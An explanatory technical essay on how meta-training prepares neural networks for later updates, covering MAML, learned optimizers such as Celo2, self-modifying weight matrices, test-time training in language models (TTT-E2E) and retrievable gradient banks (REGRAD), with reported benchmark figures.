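The model now solves any task in one step. During that step b does not move, because its gradient is proportional to a, which is zero. If we treat b as the body and a as the head, this is a perfect case of feature reuse, because freezing b changes nothing and its similarity before and after the step is 1. The value of b depends on the step size and the scale of the inputs (1 here), not on which slopes occur in the tasks. If a developer doubled the step size without retraining, the update would overshoot to 2s, and the model's error would be as large as it was before the update.

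Arnold and colleagues found signs of the same effect in real networks. On CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs, adding linear layers to a four-layer network raised MAML's accuracy from 70.9% to 74.4%, although such layers do not let the network compute anything new. A separate network that transformed the gradients raised a two-layer network's accuracy on Omniglot from 66.6% to 96.6%, and helped deeper networks less. They infer that the upper layers of a deep network act as a built-in optimizer for the lower ones. This is a theory about why depth helps, and they did not check whether a deep network's weights depend on the step size as b does. But it implies that a network's body can stay unchanged during adaptation and still have some weights that depend on the updates to come.

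### Larger models

Most of these experiments used networks with a few layers. Oh and colleagues also tried a 12-layer network, and BOIL still performed better. In *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining*, Africa, Weiss and colleagues (2025) studied the question in language models with 11 million to 570 million parameters. They alternated ordinary next-word prediction with first-order MAML tasks, in which the model had to identify which of 32 words was missing from a sentence. The inner loop updated only a small head, as in ANIL.

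Africa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to pick out names of people, places and organisations, and tested them on Tagalog and Cebuano, which were not in the training data. For the 65-million-parameter model, meta-training raised the F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1) from 0.088 to 0.221 when they fine-tuned only a new head, but by only 0.026 when they fine-tuned every parameter. This fits feature reuse, since the advantage was larger when the features could not change. The results for the largest model are harder to use because the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether meta-training helped it under full fine-tuning.

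Large models can adapt by reusing features even without meta-training. In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) updated a conventionally trained image classifier separately for each test image, using the 50 most similar training images. Updating only the last layer raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.3% to 79.4%. On handwritten digits, updating the whole network brought no meaningful gain over updating the last layer alone. They conclude that the updates re-weight concepts the model already has. The benefit shrank as models grew, including in language models of up to 7 billion parameters.

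Other fine-tuning results are less uniform. *SliceFine* (2025) reports that a language model's features stayed close to the originals when it learned to recognise paraphrases, but moved further when it learned to judge sentiment or grammar. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) found that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters reshaped its deep layers considerably, even though the parameter changes were subtle.

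### Telling the two apart

MAML's accuracy on MiniImageNet is weak evidence that a network has any knowledge of its own future changes. NIL reaches the same accuracy without changing the network, so good features are enough to explain the score. Showing that a new system is ready to change would require evidence that good features alone could not produce.

The most direct measurement is how useful the features are before and after a real update, as in the comparison with BOIL. This is better than measuring how far the parameters moved, because small parameter changes can reshape features and large feature changes can be useless. Freezing parts of the system during the update then shows where the useful change happens. In a language model, the outputs always stand for the same words, so there is no reason to expect the change to be in the head, and experimenters should try freezing several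 different blocks of layers.

A control is also necessary, in which a conventionally trained network with equally good initial features receives the same update. If the meta-trained network improves more, its initial features cannot be the whole reason. Tandon and colleagues' language model without attention comes close to such a case, because only the updates could carry information forward.

To detect a parameter like Arnold and colleagues' b, which stays fixed but suits one step size, experimenters must change the update rule and keep the starting parameters the same. Neither freezing nor a control would reveal it. If performance peaks at the step size and number of steps used in meta-training, the starting point is adjusted to that rule. Miranda and colleagues saw no such peak when they went from 1 inner step to 32, and both features and loss barely changed.

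Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, studied models in which a small internal network takes gradient steps as the input arrives, to fit pairs of vectors computed from that input. Giving finished models extra steps improved the fit but made the whole model's performance worse. The researchers also reversed the sign of the updates, so that every step worsened the fit, and retrained the models from scratch. A language model trained this way did slightly better than the original, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 16.19 against 16.43. The researchers argue that the inner loop in these models mixes information from the input and does not learn in the usual sense. Because the other parameters could adjust to the reversed sign during retraining, that result does not show how a finished model would respond to a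 reversed update. The experiment with extra steps does suggest that a finished model's parameters suit a particular number of steps, whether or not those steps amount to learning.

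## What does a learned optimizer know about the network it updates?

MAML learns a network's initial parameters, whereas a learned optimizer learns the rule for updating them. A learned optimizer outputs only parameter changes, so it is a good place to look for knowledge about those changes.

### State, transition and readout

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, describe any optimizer, learned or hand-written, in terms of three parts. The state, h, is a list of numbers that carries information from one step to the next. The transition function, F, updates the state when a new gradient, g, arrives. The readout, w, turns the new state into a change in the parameter:

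$$h_{k+1} = F(h_k, g_k), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + w^\top h_{k+1}$$

The optimizers in their study use the same F and w for every parameter, but keep a separate state for each.

In momentum, a common hand-written rule, the state is a single number called the velocity. The transition multiplies the old velocity by a constant β and adds the new gradient, and the readout multiplies the result by minus the step size. Suppose the delivery app starts at 3 minutes per kilometre in a congested city, where the right rate is 5, and uses a step size of 0.01. The first gradient is −16, so the first update takes the rate to 3.16 with or without momentum. The second gradient is −14.72, so plain gradient descent adds 0.147. Momentum with β = 0.5 also includes half of the first gradient, so it adds 0.227 in total. Momentum therefore speeds up learning while successive gradients agree, but too high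 a β makes the parameter overshoot, so someone has to tune β.

In a learned optimizer, F is a small neural network, and meta-training sets its parameters and the readout. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a recurrent network, as Andrychowicz and colleagues had, and gave it only the gradient as input. For each run, they sampled a problem, let the optimizer work on it for 200 steps, and averaged the loss over those steps. They worked back through all 200 steps to find how each of the optimizer's parameters had affected the average loss, and adjusted the parameters accordingly. They did this 5,000 times, with 32 runs each time. MAML's outer loop also works back through training steps, but through far fewer, and it adjusts the network's initial parameters rather than an optimizer's parameters.

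### Momentum that nobody wrote

The researchers meta-trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks. Two were solving random linear regression problems and finding the lowest point of the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-parameter test with a curved valley. The other two were training neural networks, one with 8,577 parameters to separate two crescents of points and one with 82,250 to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. As baselines, they tuned three hand-written rules (momentum, RMSProp and Adam), trying 2,500 settings of each rule on each task. The learned optimizer had the lowest average loss on all four tasks. On linear regression, momentum was still reducing the loss late in the run, but the learned optimizer had a lower average loss because it made faster progress early on.

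To find out how the optimizers worked, the researchers froze the state and plotted the parameter change against the gradient. For plain gradient descent this plot is a straight line, and its slope gives the step size. Momentum shifts the line up or down according to the velocity. They also looked for fixed points, which are states that stay put when the gradient is zero. Near a fixed point, a linear approximation splits the state into independent parts, called modes, each of which follows:

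$$v_j^{k+1} = \beta_j v_j^k + \alpha_j g^k + \text{constant}$$

This is the momentum rule with many velocities. A mode with β close to 0 loses its contents almost immediately, while a slow mode, with β close to 1, accumulates gradients over many steps.

The equation alone is weak evidence, because any smooth recurrent network approximately follows it near a fixed point. The stronger evidence is that the optimizers did settle at fixed points, and that one or two slow modes accounted for their behaviour there on three of the tasks. Moving the state along a slow mode shifted the plotted line just as changing the velocity does in momentum. The MNIST results were messier, with a line of fixed points and several modes that resembled momentum.

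The most convincing case is an optimizer for linear regression at a stage of meta-training when it performed exactly as well as tuned momentum. One of its modes stood out, and that mode's β and step size matched the best values for those problems, which the researchers could also derive by algebra. Running that mode alone reproduced the whole optimizer's behaviour almost exactly. With further meta-training, the optimizer outperformed momentum.

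Three other mechanisms turned up, each fitted to its task:

- **Gradient clipping.** Above a certain gradient, the parameter change levels off, which prevents a freak gradient from causing a huge step. On linear regression nearly all gradients fell below that level. On the Rosenbrock function, which has abrupt changes of slope, a noticeable share fell above it. On MNIST, very large gradients produced smaller changes than moderately large ones, and the researchers could not say why.
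- **A step-size schedule.** On linear regression and MNIST, the state keeps moving even when every gradient is zero. The readout ignores this movement, so the parameter does not change, but the effective step size rises and then falls. In effect, the optimizer contains a clock.
- **Step-size adaptation.** When large gradients persist, the state moves towards other fixed points, where the effective step size is smaller. RMSProp and Adam also take smaller steps after large gradients, but they do it by dividing by a running average of the gradient's size.

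On MNIST, the optimizer also used smaller steps for some kinds of parameter than for others. The researchers stress that this is only a correlation.

These optimizers are the clearest case of meta-training producing structure that nobody wrote in but that researchers can recover. The outer loop scored only the average loss, and nobody programmed the recurrent network to keep a velocity or supplied a value for β. Yet the network contains a number that functions as β, and researchers can compare it with the correct value. This gives tests for tacit knowledge a specific quantity to examine. The delivery company's starting rate of 2.6 provides no such quantity, since it mixes information about journey times with information about the update. In the optimizer, information about the problems can be partly separated from information about the update, because accumulating gradients is a general method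 of updating, while the particular β reflects the problems met in meta-training.

The analysis has worked this well only on small problems with short runs. Maheswaranathan and colleagues say that even there they can't fully explain how the mechanisms work together.

### From thousands of chip-months to less than an hour

For a long time, learned optimizers were of little practical use because they failed on problems unlike those of their meta-training. Andrychowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that theirs generalized well to new tasks "with similar structure". Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google then tried to cover as many structures as possible. Their 2022 paper, *VeLO*, presented an optimizer that needs no tuning and that, on 14% of their test tasks, reduced the loss more than 16 times as fast as Adam with a tuned step size. Its meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's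 chip for machine learning). An independent evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), disputed VeLO's speed, the quality of its solutions and its freedom from tuning. VeLO also needs the total number of training steps in advance, which it uses to estimate how much of the run remains.

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, report that VeLO did not generalize to tasks above 600 million parameters. They meta-trained their own optimizer, Celo2, in 4.5 GPU-hours on tasks that involved training tiny networks on 8-by-8-pixel images for at most 2,000 steps. They then used Celo2 to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than those networks. Celo2 remained stable and outperformed both VeLO and a tuned AdamW, the variant of Adam that is standard for large models. It also worked on an image model over 50,000 steps.

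Celo2 generalizes better partly because it learns only the direction of each update and leaves the step size and its schedule to the user. Its predecessor, Celo, also learned a schedule, which Moudgil and colleagues blame for its failure on large tasks. In tests of a simplified Celo2 on a small language model, the final loss was 3.81. It rose to 3.90 when the optimizer also learned a multiplier for the size of each update, and to 3.96 without a fixed rescaling of the optimizer's outputs. Randomly rescaling the networks' parameters during meta-training, which varies the gradients the optimizer receives, had the largest effect, and without it the loss was 4.42. The right step size and schedule seem to depend on the particular network and the length of the run, while a good direction transfers more easily.

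Huang, Thérien and colleagues improved the meta-training of Celo2 in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (July 2026). Simulated runs normally start from random parameters, so an optimizer gets plenty of practice at the beginning of training and little at the later stages, where it tends to fail. The researchers saved the lowest-loss state from a run and started most later runs from such states. To keep meta-training stable, they had the optimizer imitate a hand-written rule early on. The new version beat AdamW on every task. It also beat Muon, a recent hand-written optimizer, on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was best at 1.3 billion. The researchers conclude that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

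An optimizer from October 2026 needed even less meta-training. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, spent 0.87 GPU-hours on a network of 37,389 parameters. It stores averages of past gradients, $S_h$, each covering a different stretch of the run, and chooses how much weight, $\alpha_h$, to give each one:

$$\Delta\theta = -\sum_h \alpha_h S_h$$

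The learned optimizer uses one set of weights for a group of up to 256 parameters. The networks in its meta-training had at most 8,450 parameters and were trained for 160 steps. Without being retrained, it brought BERT-Tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters, to a final loss of 3.46, compared with 3.78 for Adam. It also worked on BERT-Base, where it updated 85 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as in the largest network from its meta-training.

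There are several exceptions. On BERT-Base it only tied with Adam. On the language models, the best results came from using Adam for the word embeddings and the output layer. When it updated every parameter of a small GPT model, it did worse than Adam. On an image model it scored 31.2%, compared with 25.4% for Adam with default settings, 33.5% for a tuned AdamW and 35.2% for VeLO. In the same comparison, Celo2 averaged 6% worse than default Adam over 12 tasks, although Choi and colleagues used its recommended settings and did not tune its step size for each task.

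Choi and colleagues also tested whether the choice of weights matters. They trained an image model three times with the learned weights and three times with equal weights, keeping the overall scale the same. All three runs with learned weights finished, while all three with equal weights broke down. The learned weights therefore contribute something beyond the stored gradients.

These newer optimizers are more useful than the ones from 2020 but less informative about what meta-training can discover. Celo2 receives several running averages of the gradient as inputs, so finding momentum in it would not be surprising. The version by Huang and colleagues is also trained to imitate Muon. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' optimizers received only the current gradient, so they had to learn any memory of earlier gradients.

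### Whose knowledge is it?

A learned optimizer's state holds information about the current run, such as a velocity that summarizes the network's recent gradients. Its transition function and readout stay fixed during the run and hold what meta-training extracted from earlier runs on other networks. This fixed information is unlikely to be specific to the network now in training. Celo2 applies the same rule to a digit classifier and to a language model a million times its size, so whatever the rule contains must be about what their training has in common.

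The network being trained does not acquire the rule either, and developers normally deploy the finished network without its optimizer. Treating the two as a single system that contains a rule for its own changes would make the standard for self-knowledge too weak, because a network stored with a few lines of code for Adam would also meet it.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) give a more principled reason for treating a network and its optimizer together, arguing in *Nested Learning* that momentum and Adam are small memories that compress past gradients, much as a network's layers compress training data. A model and its training procedure then form one set of nested learning problems, whose parts differ in what they learn from and how often they change. This view is helpful for designing systems, but a shared description does not give the network access to its update rule, which would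 have to be stored in the parameters that it changes.

### Networks that write their own updates

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built such a network, reviving Schmidhuber's designs from the early 1990s. A single matrix of weights, W, processes each input x and produces four things: the ordinary output y, two vectors called the key k and the query q, and a number β that sets the step size (it has nothing to do with momentum's β). The matrix then changes itself:

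$$y_t, k_t, q_t, \beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,\big(W_{t-1}\phi(q_t) - W_{t-1}\phi(k_t)\big)\otimes\phi(k_t)$$

The function φ turns a vector into positive numbers that add up to 1, and σ maps β to a number between 0 and 1. The matrix's current response to the key is $W_{t-1}\phi(k_t)$, and its response to the query, $W_{t-1}\phi(q_t)$, serves as the new target. The outer product, ⊗, turns the difference between them into a change to the matrix that moves its response to the key towards the target. In the simplest case, $\phi(k_t)$ is 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. The update then moves one column of W part of the way towards the target and leaves the others unchanged.

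The rows that produce the key, the query and the step size are also part of W, so each update can change how the next one works. Gradient descent trains only the initial matrix, $W_0$. After that, the network changes without computing a loss or a gradient, and it receives correct answers only as additional inputs. Like MAML, this method meta-learns a starting point, but its starting point also contains the update rule.

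Irie and colleagues tested whether this helps by comparing it with DeltaNet, in which one network with fixed weights writes the weights of another. DeltaNet can change what it computes but not how it makes those changes.

| Test | DeltaNet | Self-referential matrix |
|---|---|---|
| MiniImageNet, one example per category | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| MiniImageNet, five examples | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| MiniImageNet after an unannounced switch from Omniglot | 50.4% | 53.3% |
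| Six video games, new levels (normalised score) | 18.6 | 20.0 |

On a single kind of task, self-reference did not help, and both networks scored slightly below MAML's published results. The self-referential matrix did better when the task changed without warning, where an adjustable update rule ought to help. On the games, the same network without self-modification scored 15.3, and a version that wiped its changes at regular intervals scored 16.1. Changing weights during play therefore clearly helped, but the self-referential matrix's lead over DeltaNet was smaller than the variation between runs.

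It is harder to say what the matrix has learned about changing itself. Irie and colleagues found that its step sizes stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, but could not interpret them further. They also warn that its modifications are not guaranteed to preserve its original training objective. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could extract a momentum constant from a separate optimizer, but here the same weights encode the update rule and perform the task, and the rule keeps changing.

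Behrouz and colleagues extended the idea to language models. Their starting point was Titans, an earlier design with a memory that learns while the model reads. In the self-modifying version, separate small networks produce the keys, the values to store, the step size η and a retention factor α, and another serves as the main memory. Each of these networks, M, also generates its own target, $\hat{v}$, and then learns to produce it in response to the key:

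$$M_t = M_{t-1}\big(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) - \eta_t \nabla \mathcal{L}(M_{t-1};\, k_t, \hat{v}_t), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert M(k_t) - \hat{v}_t\rVert^2$$

The first term weakens old content, especially content stored under similar keys, and the second takes a gradient step towards the new target. Because the same rule updates the networks that produce η and α, the model changes its own step size and rate of forgetting as it processes text. Whether the self-generated targets are good depends on the outer loop, which meta-trains the starting state of every network across many texts, and not on the formula itself.

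The full model, Hope, adds a chain of layers that update at different rates, so that the slower layers can retain information the faster ones lose. With 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, against 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a standard transformer, the design behind most language models. Transformers were better at finding details in a text. In one test of extracting facts from documents, the transformer scored 67.3% and Hope scored 41.9%.

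It isn't clear how much of this comes from self-modification, since Hope also differs from Titans in its layered memory. Some of the most striking results don't involve self-modification. In one, models had to learn two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A conventional model that relied on the text in its context lost most of its ability to translate them, while a version that combined ordinary attention with three extra levels of memory kept almost all of it.

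A test of parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) comes closer to isolating self-reference. DeltaNet scored 98% on one set of strings and 10% on another, while Irie and colleagues' matrix and Hope each scored 100% on both sets. But an LSTM, a recurrent network whose weights stay fixed after training, also scored 100% on both, so a network can solve this problem without modifying itself.

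## Can language models be prepared to keep learning while in use?

The self-referential matrix and Hope both generate parts of their own update rule. A simpler approach uses plain gradient descent and prepares a language model's starting parameters for it, as MAML does with small image classifiers. Tandon and colleagues did this in December 2025 with TTT-E2E (end-to-end test-time training). As the model reads, it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) and takes gradient steps to reduce its prediction errors.

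### Training for the loss after updating

The updates themselves are an old idea, which researchers call dynamic evaluation. Suppose a novel has a character called Mrs Quill, and the model can see only the latest token. It can't guess "Quill" the first time it reads "Mrs", but a gradient step on that mistake makes "Quill" more likely the next time. If $W_{t-1}$ stands for the weights just before token t, and $\ell_t$ for the loss on that token, the update is:

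$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

The model predicts each token before it learns from it, so the same loss works as a fair test and as a training signal. TTT-E2E differs from most dynamic evaluation in how it chooses the starting weights, $W_0$. The usual practice is to minimise the first of these two averages over a text of T tokens, and TTT-E2E minimises the second:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_0), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{E2E}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

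The naive objective scores the starting weights $W_0$ on the whole text, as though no updates would follow. In the other objective, every term after the first depends on $W_0$ through all the earlier updates, so the outer loop has to differentiate through them, as in MAML. Unlike MAML, which needs a collection of separate tasks, this method treats each training text as a task.

Tandon and colleagues compared these two objectives using a transformer without attention, with only two blocks and passages of 128 tokens. Updating barely helped after naive training, but after training on the second objective, the model's loss kept falling as the passage went on. Both versions had the same architecture and the same form of update, so the difference comes from the starting weights.

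### The full-size model

Updating after every token is slow, because each step must wait for the previous one. It is also unstable, because one odd token can produce an enormous gradient. The full model therefore takes one step per batch of about 1,000 tokens. Without attention, it could not use the earlier tokens within each batch, so the full model restores attention with a window of about 8,000 tokens. The window keeps recent text word for word, and the weights hold a compressed version of what came before.

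Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. TTT-E2E keeps most of the weights fixed and updates only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks. Updating the attention, embedding or normalisation layers in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. Updating a quarter of the blocks is a compromise between storage and computation. In a model with 24 blocks, updating one or three provided too little storage, and the model's performance fell behind that of full attention as texts got longer. Updating six was enough to keep up, and updating twelve was hardly better. Each updated block also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed to preserve knowledge from pre-training. Tandon and colleagues chose these limits for performance rather than control, and they warn that other set-ups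 may need different ones.

Their largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. The researchers tested them on books, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. TTT-E2E had a slightly lower loss than full attention at every length. The same window attention without updates had the highest loss at the full length. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two designs with a fixed-size memory, also did worse relative to full attention as the context grew. TTT-E2E processed a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast as full attention, which has to compare each new token with every earlier one.

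The inner loop's objective also contributed. Liu and colleagues had questioned whether inner loops that fit pairs of vectors learn anything in the usual sense. Tandon and colleagues started with such a model and lowered its loss from 2.819 to 2.806 by replacing the inner loop's objective with next-token prediction. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that an objective designed for storing information does not necessarily help a model predict the next token.

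### A lead that begins before the first update

TTT-E2E already did better than full attention in the first 1,000 tokens, before its first update. Up to that point, the two models do the same computation and differ only in their weights. This is surprising because, in the delivery example, the starting point that did best after the update had done worst before it.

The training objective may explain this. MAML scores the starting weights only after an update, whereas TTT-E2E also scores them on the opening of each text, before any update. Tandon and colleagues argue that conventional weights have to be good at every position in a long text, while their starting weights need to be good only at the opening, because updates will supply new weights for the rest. If they are right, training the starting weights for later updates changes how they perform even when no update takes place.

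A lower loss doesn't prove that the model learned from the text. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, took the loss curves from the TTT-E2E paper and found that its lead over full attention stays roughly constant for the first 8,000 tokens. We would expect the lead to grow if the updates were helping the model learn from the text. They also estimate that the changed weights increase the memory needed for each text by about half at that length, so the comparison isn't on equal terms. Their method, sleep, makes extra passes over each stretch of text to refine the model's stored representations, without gradient steps. Sleep models start slightly behind an ordinary transformer but gain an advantage that grows with the context. Lee and colleagues suspect that TTT-E2E is less flexible because, like MAML, it relies on a fixed loss and a fixed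 update rule.

The criticism is fair for short contexts, where TTT-E2E's attention window still covers the whole text and the updates can add the least, but it has little bearing on longer ones. The model with three updated layers fell behind as the context grew and the model with six did not, which is hard to explain unless the updates carry information forward.

### What the updates keep and what they lose

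That information does not include exact details. Tandon and colleagues hid a short pass-key in a long, irrelevant text and asked the models to retrieve it. At 128,000 tokens, full attention succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 6% for TTT-E2E and 7% for window attention without updates. The researchers attribute this to compression, which leaves out details that seem irrelevant.

Updates without preparation have similar limits. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) tested them on recent open models, updating part of the MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks once every 128 tokens. Loss on books fell by 5–8% in three models with conventional attention, so such updates are more useful in practice than the two-block demonstration suggests. It fell by less than 1% in two models whose attention layers are mostly Gated DeltaNet layers. Saka's explanation is that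 those layers already adapt to the text as each token arrives.

None of this helped the models find facts. On one retrieval test, cutting the text to its last 2,000 tokens lowered a 27-billion-parameter model's score from 87% to 40%. When the model had first updated its weights on the whole text, it scored 38%. Saka concludes that the updates pick up a document's style and vocabulary. He expects models trained for updating, including TTT-E2E, to do better at retrieval, but the pass-key results don't support this.

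*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adds updates during use to models that have already been released. Each update's target is the model's own internal state at the next token. The method raised scores on LongBench-v2, a test of questions about long documents, by 5.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 points for Mistral-7B.

Adapting a released model also avoids much of the slow training that is TTT-E2E's main drawback. At a context of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most pre-training, TTT-E2E takes 3.4 times as long to train as full attention, partly because the standard fast attention software can't compute gradients of gradients. At 128,000 tokens, it trains 1.2 times as fast as full attention. Tandon and colleagues think TTT-E2E training could start from an ordinary pre-trained model, but they have not tried it.

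The model also learns from its own writing, taking a learning step after every 1,000 or so tokens it generates. In a limited test, its 8,000-token continuations of books were more predictable to another language model than those of a model with full attention, and the researchers found about 20 samples reasonable. They tested only base models, which have not been trained as assistants. It is still unknown whether a chatbot would get better or worse by learning from its own side of a long conversation.

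### A gradient step that stands in for a prompt

Saka also tried to write single facts into a model's weights by taking repeated gradient steps on a sentence. After 30 facts, a 4-billion-parameter model recalled 23% of them when the question used different words. Its score on school mathematics problems had fallen from 86.5% to 48.5%, mostly because it stopped giving answers in the required format. The same kind of model can use a fact quite flexibly when the fact is in the prompt.

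Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, tried to give gradient steps the same effect. Take a text c and a question q. The original language model, with the text in its prompt, acts as the teacher and assigns probabilities $P_{\text{teacher}}$ to possible answers. The model in training takes one gradient step on the text and then has to answer without seeing it:

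$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla L(c,\theta), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_{(c,q)} \text{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, q)\,\big\|\,P_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid q)\big) + \lambda L_{\text{LM}}(\theta)$$

KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and the last term keeps the model good at ordinary text. Training uses the teacher's answers, so no one has to supply correct ones. A version that used correct answers did about as well.

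The experiments used a model with a billion parameters. The meta-trained model was highly accurate on the easiest task, which was to learn a sentence such as "The first person to walk on Mars is Evan Armstrong" and then complete a paraphrase with the name. It did less well when the sentence began with the name and the question began with the description. Language models often fail to reverse facts in this way, and meta-training reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

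Two harder tasks were to answer questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and to continue a Wikipedia text (WikiText). These are the results for the version with correct answers:

| Model and method | SQuAD | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, text in the prompt | 87.7% | 43.0% |
| Original model, one step on the text | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| Meta-trained model, one step on the text | 58.6% | 37.2% |
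| Meta-trained adapter, one step on the text | 72.0% | 38.3% |

Meta-training closed about a quarter of the gap between a gradient step and a prompt on SQuAD, and more than half of it on WikiText. The last row uses LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, together called an adapter. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the adapter did better on SQuAD because it has so few parameters that it needs less training data.

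In one example, the models were asked where in Scotland the V&A museum planned to open a gallery. Both initially answered Edinburgh. After a step on the relevant passage, the original model still answered Edinburgh, while the meta-trained model gave the correct answer, Dundee. When the step used a randomly chosen passage instead, accuracy on SQuAD fell to 29.7%, below the 35.2% that the original model scored with no passage. The improvement therefore depends on what the passage says, not just on greater skill at this type of question.

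A very simple change to a model's starting weights can make ordinary gradient steps more useful. When the researchers restricted meta-training to a rank-1 change, the simplest kind of change to a weight matrix, the model scored 59.4% on SQuAD, as good as the 58.6% from unrestricted meta-training.

But the method works only for the kind of text used in meta-training. A model meta-trained on WikiText and then fine-tuned on SQuAD scored 47.8% on SQuAD after one update step, hardly better than the original model's 47.3%. The method also failed to make models retain several texts at once. After updates on 16 passages, the model prepared for a single passage scored 39.6%, while the original model scored 42.6%. A model prepared for 16 passages scored 46.6%, still far below its score after updates on just one.

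### Gradients kept in a database

A developer who wants a model to know thousands of documents could avoid this interference by applying only the updates needed for a particular question. Su, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrievable Gradients*, built such a system, called REGRAD. It computes and stores a gradient for every document in advance, then adds a few of these gradients to the model when a question arrives.

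The system freezes the language model and changes only a LoRA adapter. In meta-training, it computes a gradient on each of several passages and updates the adapter with their sum. The outer loop then scores the model's answer to a question about those passages, which are not in the prompt. It adjusts the adapter's starting parameters, θ, and a set of step sizes, α, so that gradients from plain text become useful for answering questions.

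After meta-training, θ and α stay fixed. REGRAD goes through the document collection, computes the gradient $g_i$ of each passage, and stores it in what the researchers call a Gradient Bank. For a question q, a search engine finds the three most relevant passages, and the system applies their gradients:

$$\theta_q = \theta - \alpha \odot (g_1 + g_2 + g_3)$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each part of the adapter has its own step size. The system restores θ after the model answers. Adding the gradients is valid because REGRAD computed them all at the same θ, so their sum is the gradient of the three passages' combined loss. For the same reason, a developer who retrained the adapter would have to recompute the whole bank.

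Su and colleagues tested REGRAD on nine sets of questions about general knowledge, law and medicine. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average scores were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model, no documents | 50.3 |
| Fine-tuned model, no documents | 58.8 |
| Fine-tuned model, documents in the prompt | 61.3 |
| REGRAD, no documents in the prompt | 64.4 |
| REGRAD, documents in the prompt | 67.3 |

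Fine-tuning without any documents achieved more than half of REGRAD's 14-point gain over the original model, so the remaining 5.6 points are a fairer measure of what the stored gradients add. REGRAD also scored lower than putting the documents in the prompt on some individual tests, including one that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

Without meta-training, the stored gradients made the model worse than no update at all, on every benchmark and at every model size tested. Su and colleagues explain that such gradients help a model reproduce a document's wording, which is of little use for answering questions. Meta-training sets both the starting point and the step sizes, so this result doesn't show which matters more, and a badly chosen step size can do a lot of damage alone. In another comparison, the researchers kept the meta-trained starting point but replaced the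 relevant gradients with random ones from the bank. This was only marginally better than no update, so most of the benefit comes from using gradients from the relevant documents.

REGRAD also avoids the damage that builds up when a developer keeps training one set of parameters on new documents. When the researchers kept training an adapter this way, its average score on three tests rose to 31.9 at 7,500 documents, then fell to 27.8 at 10,000. REGRAD's score rose from 37.7 at 2,500 documents to 44.1 at 10,000, because a larger bank is more likely to contain the right passage.

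Answering takes only slightly longer than with the original model (31 milliseconds instead of 28). The main drawback is storage. For a billion-parameter model, each gradient takes up a few hundred kilobytes, while the passage it comes from has at most 200 tokens, or about a kilobyte of text. Meta-training also requires questions with known answers, and the result transfers poorly to new fields. When Su and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model a starting point meta-trained on general knowledge, its medical score was 45.5, well below the original model's 59.7. Further meta-training on medical questions raised it to 61.7.

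REGRAD comes closer than the other methods to keeping an explicit record of how a network should change. Su and colleagues write that a gradient encodes "how the model parameters should change in response to a particular document". But the system stores this record in a database outside the network and computes it only once it has the document. The meta-trained starting parameters make these gradients useful but don't contain any of them.

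### What each start is ready for

| | TTT-E2E | Simulated prompting | REGRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks | All parameters, or an adapter | An adapter |
| How long the change lasts | Until the end of the text | As long as the developer keeps it | One question |
| What the start was trained to expect | Many steps in sequence, each followed by more of the same text | Usually one step on one text, then a question about it | One combined step on several passages, then a question about them |

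Good initial features can't account for the results of any of these methods, whereas they could for MAML's results on MiniImageNet. When a conventionally trained model received similar updates, it gained much less or got worse. But this readiness to learn is narrow, and depends on the kind of text, how many texts arrive together, and what the model has to do afterwards. Developers can prepare a model for quite different material if they simulate it in meta-training. For example, *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) prepares a model to take gradient steps on several of its own attempts at a problem and then write a better final solution.

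None of the three methods in the table has yet produced a model that accumulates knowledge over months of use. TTT-E2E starts each text from the same weights, and REGRAD discards its changes after every answer. Zhang and colleagues' updates could in principle stay in place, but learning 16 short passages removed most of the benefit, even for a model they had prepared for that many.

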